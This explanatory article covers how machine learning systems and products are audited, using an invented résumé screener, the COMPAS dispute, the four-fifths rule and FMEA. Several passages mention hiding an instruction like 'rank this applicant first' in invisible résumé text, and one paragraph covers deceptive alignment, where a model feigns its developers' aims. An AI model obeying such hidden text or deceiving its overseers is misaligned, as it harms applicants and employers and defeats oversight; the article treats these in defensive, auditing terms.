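# Auditing machine learning algorithms and the products built on them

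## What an algorithm audit is, and how a product differs from a model

An algorithm audit is a structured check of an automated system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion. Most algorithm audits today concern machine learning, meaning software that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Auditors have examined programs that rank job applicants, recognise faces, recommend videos and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some auditors work for the company that built the system; others are consultants, regulators, journalists or academics. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts 341 academic audit studies at computing conferences between 2018 and 2022.

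Vecchione, Barocas and Levy observe in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) that the word "audit" now covers almost any empirical study of an algorithm. In law, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, it can mean a company's review of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. An employer who hears that a hiring tool "passed an audit" therefore learns very little without knowing what the auditor examined, against which standard, and for whom.

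### The parts of an audit

Suppose a software company sells a résumé screener to employers. An applicant uploads a file, and the product extracts the text. A language model, which the company buys from an outside supplier, then scores the application from 0 to 100 against the job description. A rule passes every application that scores 70 or more. A recruiter sees the passing applications as a ranked list and decides whom to interview. The software company is an integrator, meaning it builds a product on a model, in this case one that another company trained.

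| Part of the audit | Meaning | Invented example for the résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The system, process or organisation under audit | The current version of the screener, as one employer uses it |
| Criteria | The measurable conditions that the object must meet | Each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's |
| Evidence | Verifiable records, observations and test results | Six months of application logs, and scores for a set of test résumés |
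| Auditor | The person or team that carries out the check | An outside audit firm |
| Conclusion | The overall judgement, after all the findings | The screener meets the criterion for sex but not for age |
| Reader | Whoever will rely on the report | The employer, who must decide whether to renew the licence |

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the guidelines for audits of an organisation's policies and procedures, but allows other uses if the auditors have the right competence. The guidelines distinguish a finding, which results from comparing evidence with the criteria, from a conclusion, which the auditor reaches after considering all the findings and the purpose of the audit. For example, an auditor might find that the screener's selection rates are acceptable but that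 recruiters overrule its ranking without recording why. The auditor would still have to decide what to tell the employer.

Birhane and colleagues allow an audit's criteria to be vague, such as a list of ethical principles, or exact, such as the four-fifths rule, the American hiring guideline behind the 80% figure in the table. They are stricter about what can be audited. It has to be a specific system, ideally one in real use, although a widely used open-source model can stand in for a commercial one. They exclude studies of models that researchers trained only for the study, and studies of fairness in the abstract. They also require the auditors to be separate from the engineers who built the system, even if both work for the same company.

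Whether an audit must have consequences is less settled. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for DNA-analysis software, treats an audit as more than a performance analysis, because the audited organisation must also be accountable for acting on the result. It also acknowledges that audits often fail to produce accountability. Requiring them to succeed would exclude many real audits from the definition, so it seems better to require only that they aim for accountability, as Birhane and colleagues do.

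### Evaluations, red-teaming, impact assessments and certificates

An evaluation measures what a model or system does. Submitting 500 test résumés to the screener and recording the scores is an evaluation. An audit can use those scores as evidence, but it also needs a criterion for acceptable scores and some proof that the tested version is the one employers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit may involve both.

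A red-team exercise is an attempt to make a system fail. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, describes two aims that call for different people. A search for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to try what they like, while a test of one safeguard benefits from specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. For the screener, a red team might hide the sentence "rank this applicant first" in white text on a white page, then repeat the trick to confirm that any weakness it reveals is real.

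If a red team makes 300 independent attempts without finding a failure, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but it cannot distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from zero. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated where this kind of limit falls and checked eight evaluation suites against it. The suites were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

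An impact assessment examines whom a system could affect and how. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), proposals for such assessments typically have the company do the work internally, whereas an external audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that its readers can act on. The German Marshall Fund instead distinguishes the two by their standards, with an assessment comparing a firm with its own goals and an audit comparing it with standards set by others. This distinction is too strict for general use, since ISO includes an organisation's own policies among the possible audit criteria. But the German Marshall Fund's concern about judging firms by their own goals is sound. It cites a privacy assessment from Google that suggested perfect compliance over a period in which several court rulings went against the company's services.

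Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. It can follow an audit and document the result, as *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) describes, but a certificate covers only what the standard requires. ISO/IEC 42001, a prominent standard from December 2023, covers policy, roles, staff competence, supplier oversight, monitoring and internal audit, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). These are all features of the organisation, so an integrator could manage them well, hold the certificate and still sell a screener that treats one group of applicants unfairly.

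### Where algorithm auditing comes from

The experimental side of the field comes from research on discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues recount that American civic groups worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document race relations. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies of the housing market. Researchers in this tradition sent out matched testers, who were as alike as possible except in the characteristic under study, and compared how landlords or sellers treated them.

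Later researchers sent résumés instead of testers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with fictitious résumés, four to each employer, and varied whether the name sounded white or Black. Mökander (2023) reports in *Auditing of AI* that résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to draw a callback. Such studies deceive employers, but courts have accepted them as legal, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023).

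*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) applied the approach to internet platforms. Researchers there often use "sock puppets", programs that impersonate users, in place of testers or letters. As in earlier audits, they change one characteristic, hold the rest constant and compare the outcomes. An outsider can do this without the cooperation of the organisation under study.

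A known weakness of the method is that each study captures one moment in a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 field experiments on racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, yet the review found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Someone who audited the screener's scores and ignored the recruiter could likewise miss discrimination that happens later in the process.

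Algorithm auditing takes from financial auditing the practice of having an independent auditor report to people outside the company. Mökander dates the modern history of financial auditing from 1844, when Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. In the 1980s, financial auditors began to assess the processes that create risks as well as check past transactions. Algorithm auditors have adopted both approaches, so some test a system's outputs and others review how the company manages quality.

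The two traditions have different aims. Researchers who test for discrimination usually want to expose it. The accounting scholar Michael Power called financial audit a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. Algorithm auditors include people with each aim, and it helps readers to know which kind wrote a given report.

When companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors at first worked "around the computer" and kept to manual procedures, according to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, which auditors then had to examine directly.

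The standard definition of a software audit, from the engineering body IEEE, is an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to regulations, standards, plans and specifications. The auditor can therefore examine design documents and development procedures as well as the finished program. This approach only partly applies to machine learning, because a learned model's behaviour emerges from millions or billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that the usual evidence, such as test suites and formal checks, works when a program's logic is explicit.

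### The model and the product

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A product is the model together with its data feeds, instructions, software, interface and the people who use it. In the screener, the model turns text into a score, and the product also includes everything else from the upload page to the recruiter's decision. Integration means joining the model to those other parts.

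European law makes a similar distinction. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, in the text on *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential components that become AI systems only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which typically count as systems because they have some form of interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the Act seeks to give model providers and system providers different obligations. For the screener, the model's supplier and the integrator would each have their own obligations.

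Suppose two integrators buy the same model. Each tests it on clean text and finds the scores reasonable. The first integrator's software extracts text correctly from all the common résumé layouts. The second's reads straight across the page, so it mixes job titles into the list of skills when a résumé has two columns. An accountant whose résumé scores 82 in the first product scores 57 in the second, falls below the cut-off of 70 and never reaches a recruiter. The model would give the same text the same score in either product. No test of the model on clean text would reveal the fault, and the integrator can fix it without changing the model.

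The software around a model can also make up for the model's weaknesses. Suppose the model sometimes returns no score for a very long résumé. The product would reject the applicant if it treated the missing score as a zero, but it can avoid that harm by sending the résumé to a recruiter.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold that the company recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that its 80% threshold was the default and so was likely to reflect actual use. Vecchione and colleagues favour testing under actual conditions, and a default is a reasonable guess at those unless there is evidence that customers change it. But a test at 80% doesn't measure the error rate at 99%. Each result holds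 for one configuration, so a report needs to give the product's settings as well as the model's name.

A product's risks also depend on its purpose and the people who use it. Raji and colleagues note that the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with drastically different risks. Vecchione and colleagues cite research in which judges followed the recommendations of risk-assessment software inconsistently, which could bring back biases that a check of the software alone would not catch. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one part of a system and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

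### Who audits, and with what access

An organisation carries out a first-party audit on itself. A second-party audit comes from a customer or business partner, such as an employer that checks the screener before buying it. A third-party audit comes from an independent outsider, such as a certification body or a government agency.

These definitions follow ISO, but other writers use the same labels differently. If the integrator hires a consultant to audit the screener on its behalf, the audit is first-party under ISO's definition but second-party under the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024). Some people would call it third-party, as *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes. Asking who chose and paid the auditor is safer than relying on the label.

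Auditors also differ in how much of a system they can see, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the usual terms for these levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine all of the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can train it further as a test.

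Access can vary across the parts of a product. The integrator can inspect every line of its own text extractor and cut-off rule but may have only black-box access to the model it buys. A journalist may have access only to the upload page and may never learn the score a test résumé received.

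## Choosing the claim, the system boundary and the pass mark

Before gathering evidence, an auditor has to choose the claim to test, the people it concerns, the parts of the system to include, the metric, and the threshold for a pass. These choices deserve as much scrutiny as the tests themselves, because two competent auditors can apply different criteria to the same data and reach opposite verdicts.

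### The claim and the people it concerns

Vendors often make claims about their products that are too vague to test. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* notes that employers struggle to compare hiring vendors on discrimination because all of them make strong claims about "unbiased models". An auditor has to restate such a claim so that evidence could contradict it. For the résumé screener, a testable version might be that between January and June, with the cut-off at 70, it passed applicants of every racial group at least 80% as often as applicants from the group with the highest pass rate.

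This version covers only selection rates. A screener that scored résumés at random would probably satisfy it but would be useless to the employer. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that the question for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination. An employer would usually want an auditor to test both claims, and the screener could pass on one and fail on the other.

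The auditor also lists the people whom the system affects and divides them into groups that might fare differently. Leaving out a group can hide a serious fault. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica analysed its use in Broward County, Florida, and published the results in May 2016. The findings on race became famous, but ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* also reports a difference by sex. Among defendants with a high-risk score, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who interpreted the score the same way for both would have overestimated the risk from women. The developer, Northpointe, offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

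### The system boundary

The boundary determines which components, versions, settings and customers the audit covers. Brookings compares two audits of hiring companies with very different boundaries. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which read the company's documents on a single assessment and interviewed staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. At Pymetrics, researchers from Northeastern University examined documents, data and source code for seven models, some of which they picked at random from recent clients. They also generated artificial data to stress-test the code.

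Both audits concluded that what they had examined met a legal standard for non-discrimination. The Pymetrics audit had far more evidence behind it, but someone who read only the conclusions could easily have given the two equal weight. Selecting models at random makes it harder for a vendor to put forward only its best ones.

For the résumé screener, the auditor could draw the boundary around the model, around the software from upload to cut-off, or around the whole process up to the invitation to interview. The choice should depend on the claim being tested. The auditor can test "The model scores equivalent text equally" by examining only the model, but to test "Applicants have a fair chance of an interview", the auditor must also examine the text extractor, the cut-off and the recruiter.

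### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. It treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk" and, for most of its analysis, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

ProPublica then compared false positive rates, meaning the share of non-reoffenders who had a higher-risk score. The rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the score treated the two groups differently.

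Northpointe relied on another criterion, calibration, under which people with the same score should reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. ProPublica's own figures gave this some support, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the case to show that the verdict depends on the specification. The auditing tool AVOIR could confirm both sides' claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

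The conflict is arithmetical, so a better model would not necessarily remove it. In the invented example below, a score flags people as higher risk in two groups that reoffend at different rates. The score is equally reliable in both groups because 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. This is a simple form of calibration, with one cut-off instead of ten score levels. The score also flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group.

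| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 160 of 600 = 27% |

Group X has more reoffenders, so the score flags more people there and makes more mistakes. It also has fewer non-reoffenders to share those mistakes among. In general,

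false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × c

where *p* is the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends), *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *c* is the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. If *v* and *c* are equal across groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the score makes no false accusations at all.

The developer could equalise the false positive rates by flagging only 333 people in group X, of whom 200 reoffend. About 60% of flagged people would still reoffend, and the group's false positive rate would fall to 27%. But the developer would then flag only 40% of group X's reoffenders, against 60% of group Y's, so the disparity would move from false positives to missed reoffenders.

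In ProPublica's data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The gap in false positive rates was wider than in the table because the score also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders, compared with 52% of white reoffenders.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset. Correcting it lowered the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error also distorted the share of flagged people who reoffended, which Northpointe's argument depends on, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. An auditor's choice of metric therefore determines which data errors matter most.

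The right criterion depends on the purpose. Calibration matters to a judge, who needs a score of 7 to mean the same thing for every defendant, while the false positive rate matters to a defendant who would not reoffend but could go to jail because of the score. An auditor can report both, but choosing which one the system must satisfy is a legal and moral decision, and the auditor should say who made it.

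### An accurate model can predict the wrong thing

ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to measure reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model can predict arrests accurately and still overestimate that group's offending. Neither false positive rates nor calibration would reveal this, because both are calculated as if the arrest record were correct.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented a similar fault in health care, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a commercial score that helped a hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. The model predicted each patient's future health-care costs, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly equal costs. But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need. The health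 system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the predicted costs understated Black patients' need.

At the cutoff score for automatically identifying patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until need at the cutoff was equal, the Black share of the identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost. It reduced the bias, measured as the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score, by 84%.

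An auditor who accepted cost as the target would have passed the original model. For the screener, the equivalent question is what a score of 82 predicts. If the supplier trained the model on past recruiters' decisions, a high score may mean only that those recruiters would have liked the résumé. Performance reviews are a better target, but Brookings points out that they reflect the workplace as well as the worker's skill. The auditor could compare the scores with a separate measure, such as a work-sample test marked by people who have not seen the scores.

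### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A hiring auditor rarely has the data to calculate false positive rates, because an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Many hiring audits therefore compare selection rates. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often.

The usual American pass mark is 0.8, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), the agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a substantially worse outcome for one race, sex or ethnic group. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing law on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI. New York City's hiring audit law requires employers to publish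 impact ratios but sets no minimum.

Suppose the screener passes 400 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 150 of 500 in group B. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the threshold.

If the claim concerns only what happened to these 1,500 people, 0.75 is the exact answer. But an employer deciding whether to renew the licence wants to know how the screener treats applicants in general, and these 1,500 are a sample of them. A standard approximation gives the uncertainty. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

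√[(1 − 0.30) ÷ 150 + (1 − 0.40) ÷ 400] ≈ 0.0785

The 95% interval runs from 0.75 ÷ *e*^(1.96 × 0.0785) to 0.75 × *e*^(1.96 × 0.0785), or about 0.64 to 0.87. The whole interval lies below 1, which is strong evidence that the screener passes group B less often. But the interval includes 0.8. If the long-run ratio were exactly 0.8, chance alone would produce a result of 0.75 or lower about one time in five.

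The verdict now depends on a rule that the auditor should have written down beforehand:

- If the screener fails whenever the observed ratio is below 0.8, it fails.
- If it fails only when the whole interval is below 0.8, it does not fail.
- If it passes only when the whole interval is above 0.8, it does not pass.

It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. An integrator that advertises compliance with the four-fifths rule should have to meet the last of these conditions, and someone who accuses it of breaking the rule should have to show that the whole interval is below 0.8. Neither could do so with these data, although the gap between the groups is real. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.71 to 0.79, and the accuser would succeed.

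Under the regulation, a difference in selection rates can count as adverse impact even when the ratio is above 0.8, if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitively appealing but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. A ratio of selection rates can obscure a large difference in rejections. If an employer passes 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, but the second group's rejection rate is four times as high.

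The boundary can also change the result. Suppose recruiters interview 100 of the 400 applicants who passed in group A and 45 of the 150 in group B. Then 10% of all applicants in group A and 9% in group B get an interview, and the ratio rises to 0.90. The guidelines ordinarily start from the whole selection process, though in some circumstances the agencies can ask an employer to evaluate individual components. An auditor would do well to report both ratios, because the better ratio at interview doesn't help a qualified applicant whom the screener has already rejected.

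The rule's legal position is now uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring rules. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. According to the National Law Review, the federal agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

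National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims. Employers and auditors can still use 0.8 as their own criterion. But under the opinion, a claimant must show which hiring practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less disparity. A single ratio for the whole process would not show either. Evidence that the screener measures what the job requires is useful under any of these approaches, and OPM has kept its own requirement that selection procedures be job-related.

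### Fixing the criteria before seeing the results

When several metrics are defensible, a company that chooses one after seeing the results can usually find one that it passes. The simplest protection is to record the claim, groups, boundary, metric and decision rule in a dated document before anyone runs the analysis. If the auditor later has a good reason to change one of them, the report can give the result under both versions.

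*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a stricter version. Before deployment, the institution publishes a diagram of how a characteristic such as sex could influence a decision, and marks each path as allowed or forbidden. A lender might allow sex to affect a decision through the applicant's existing debts but forbid any direct effect. The auditor then estimates the share of people whose decision would change if their sex were different but the difference could affect the decision only through the forbidden paths. The paper sets the pass mark at 5%.

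The researchers tested the idea mainly on 10,000 artificial credit applicants. In one scenario, sex affected decisions only through allowed paths. The model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79, which narrowly fails the four-fifths rule. The causal measure was zero, a clear pass. In another scenario, the researchers added direct discrimination against women, and the causal measure rose to 43%.

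The weakness is that the institution draws the diagram. When the researchers left the direct path out of it, the measure fell from 43% to 1.2% and the discrimination went undetected. Publishing the diagram in advance prevents the institution from changing its account later, but an outsider still has to judge whether the diagram is complete and whether the allowed paths should be allowed, since debt levels, for instance, may reflect past discrimination.

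### Claims such as "safe"

Fairness auditors have established measures, though they disagree about them. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that safety is defined much more vaguely, and that many researchers assume they will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. They propose treating a safety requirement as a limit on the risk of a specified violation. The auditor would estimate that risk, state the uncertainty, and keep checking as the system and its users change. Vadlamani and colleagues also suggest borrowing from fields such as environmental and financial law, which already have specifications for particular uses. This gives a safety criterion a usable form, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

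The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, leaves much of the choice of pass mark to developers. It asks them to define measurable risk tiers, or other suitable criteria, for each serious risk and to justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable. An auditor can check whether a developer stayed within its own limits, but the audit won't assess whether those limits are sensible unless its scope includes that separate claim.

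An auditor can replace "safe" with several narrower claims, each specifying a harm, the conditions of use and a tolerated rate. The conditions matter because, as Vadlamani and colleagues note, a model can fail badly when people misuse it, and an audit may cover only reasonable use. For the screener, one claim might be that text hidden in a résumé raises the score by more than five points in fewer than 1% of attempts. The pass mark could be 300 independent attempts without a score increase that large, as in the earlier red-team example.

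Kaur found existing test suites far too small for rare catastrophes. The auditor might instead test whether a particular safeguard works, or whether the model can cause the harm at all. Passing either test supports only that specific claim, so the report's conclusion should name the safeguard or ability tested and avoid the word "safe".

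## Internal audits before launch

Before a product launches, employees of the company that built it are usually best placed to check it against its criteria. This check is called a first-party audit. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a procedure for such audits called SMACTR, named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document a project produces, such as a design plan or a set of test results.

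The audit checks whether a product meets the company's own declared principles, such as fairness or privacy. Ordinary quality control isn't enough to show this, because a system can work reliably and still do harm, just as a power plant can run without interruption while polluting a river.

### The five stages of SMACTR

| Stage | What goes in | Who does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
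| Scoping | The product plan and the company's stated principles | Auditors, with an ethics review board | An ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interviews with staff and records of earlier versions | Auditors, with help from product staff and engineers | A map of the system and the people responsible, and a first list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Documents on the data, the model and the design | Product staff and engineers supply them, and auditors check them | A completed checklist of documents |
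| Testing | The documents and the ranked list of failures | Auditors | Test results and a chart of risks rated high, mid or low |
| Reflection | The test results and the principles from the scoping stage | Auditors and engineers, with company leaders | A final risk analysis, a plan for fixing problems, a file of the product's history and a summary report |

During scoping, the auditors work mostly from documents rather than the product itself. They consider who the product could affect and look at similar products elsewhere. For the résumé screener, they would read the product plan and find out what went wrong with earlier hiring tools. This stage can fail if the company's principles are so vague that no product could violate them. It can also fail if all the reviewers share the same assumptions, so Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part.

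In the mapping stage, the auditors interview the people who built the product to find decisions that were each sensible but combine badly. Suppose the engineer who chose the screener's text extractor tested it only on single-column résumés, while the manager who set the cut-off at 70 assumed the text was always correct. An auditor who spoke to only one of them would probably miss the problem.

The auditors then collect documents, including two standard kinds, model cards and datasheets. A model card describes a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains, which can reveal a weakness before anyone runs a test. Raji and colleagues give the invented example of a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet for its training photographs shows that about 78% of the people in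 them were 45 or younger, so the auditors know to test the booth on older customers.

Documents are often missing or scattered across teams. The auditors can make the team write the missing ones, but a justification written after a decision is weaker evidence of why someone made it. The problem is harder for the screener's integrator because the supplier holds most of the documents about the model.

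In the testing stage, the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list. Raji and colleagues suggest estimating the likelihood of each failure partly from how often it occurs in these tests. This is a weak point in the method because testers deliberately choose difficult cases, so their failure rate may be very different from the rate among ordinary users.

The reflection stage leads to a recommendation. For the photo booth, the auditors might suggest training on more varied photographs and asking customers for permission before the smile detector runs. Raji and colleagues also imagine a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The company might delay or cancel that project.

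The hard part of this stage is deciding how close to equal the results for different groups must be for a system to pass. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that engineers will want to know this, but they leave the answer to future standards. Until those standards exist, the company has to set its own figure before testing starts.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

The list of possible failures comes from a technique called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have long used for aircraft and cars. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) describes the usual steps. The team breaks the system into functions and lists how each could fail, with the causes and effects. It then rates each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, commonly from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority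 number. Finally, it proposes remedies for the failures that matter most.

Three rows for the résumé screener might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Failure and cause | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The extractor scrambles a two-column résumé because it reads straight across the page | The product rejects a qualified applicant | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 | Test common layouts, and send doubtful extractions to a recruiter |
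| The model obeys hidden text in a résumé because it cannot reliably separate instructions from content | An unsuitable applicant reaches the recruiter | 4 | 6 | 8 | 192 | Remove invisible text before scoring |
| The model gives one ethnic group lower scores because it learned from biased hiring decisions | The product discriminates against many applicants | 9 | 4 | 5 | 180 | Compare scores for résumés that differ only in signs of ethnicity, and block the launch if the gap exceeds a set limit |

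The scrambled résumé has a high detection rating because the recruiter never sees the applicants whom the product rejects. *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* describes a hospital team that examined every failure with a risk priority number of 100 or more. The team chose that threshold partly to keep the list manageable, and all three rows would meet it.

The order of the rows is less convincing. Hidden text ranks above discrimination, although discrimination is far more serious. If someone on the team rated the likelihood of discrimination at 5 instead of 4, its number would rise to 225 and the order would reverse.

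The trouble comes from multiplying the ratings, which only put failures in order, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the ratings has no clear meaning. Quality Digest (2020) gives an example of two manufacturing faults that both score 240. One could kill a customer but rarely escapes inspection, while the other usually escapes inspection but causes only minor annoyance.

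The car industry has abandoned the risk priority number for this reason. Its 2019 handbook uses an "action priority" instead, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) sets out. The team looks up the combination of ratings in a table that gives severity the most weight, followed by likelihood and then detection. Under the handbook, a check that relies on human inspection cannot receive a detection rating better than 6. By that standard, the screener's integrator could not rate a failure as easy to detect just because a recruiter ought to notice it.

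A team can also leave a failure off its list. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams that had each analysed the use of two antibiotics, and compared their lists with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine involved missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The numbers are small, and hospital staff don't report every incident, but it is seriously worrying that both teams missed such an ordinary failure. A team that analyses the screener should start with complaints and incident records from similar products as well as its own ideas.

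Shefa and Topcu also point out that FMEA examines components one at a time, so it is poorly suited to failures that arise when components interact. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed.

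Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by looking for failures at four levels: technical components, the loop in which a system acts and checks its work, the conduct of AI agents, and the wider network and its governance. They also list a warning sign for each type of failure. For a system that is too sensitive to small changes, the sign is a large change in output when a tester rephrases the input. The screener's auditors could submit the same résumé in two layouts and compare the scores. The method helps auditors look in more places, but they still have to think of the interaction before they can look for it.

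Nobody has a good basis for rating some AI risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) covers deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. These ratings are a good reason to investigate further, but an auditor could not use them to conclude that a model is ready to launch.

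### A framework with grades

SMACTR gives auditors a sequence of tasks but no scale for judging the results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They call their process "assurance" because they want it to be constructive and to continue throughout development, but it fits the definition of an audit used here. By "third-party" they mean that the assessors come from outside the development team, and they say a company's own qualified staff can also use the framework.

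It has four parts:

- **A responsibility matrix** has a row for each of six groups, namely leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. Its columns are the stages of the project, from deciding what to build to monitoring the result. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because responsibilities differ between projects.
- **An interview guide** has questions for each group. For example, the assessor asks leaders what would cause them to shut the system down, and asks deployers how they would know when to return to an earlier version.
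- **A maturity matrix** describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", for topics such as data quality and stakeholder involvement. The assessor grades both the process that the team followed and the outcome.
- **A report template** turns those grades into one of four ratings for each stage and for the whole system. The lowest rating means that the assessor did not have enough access to judge.

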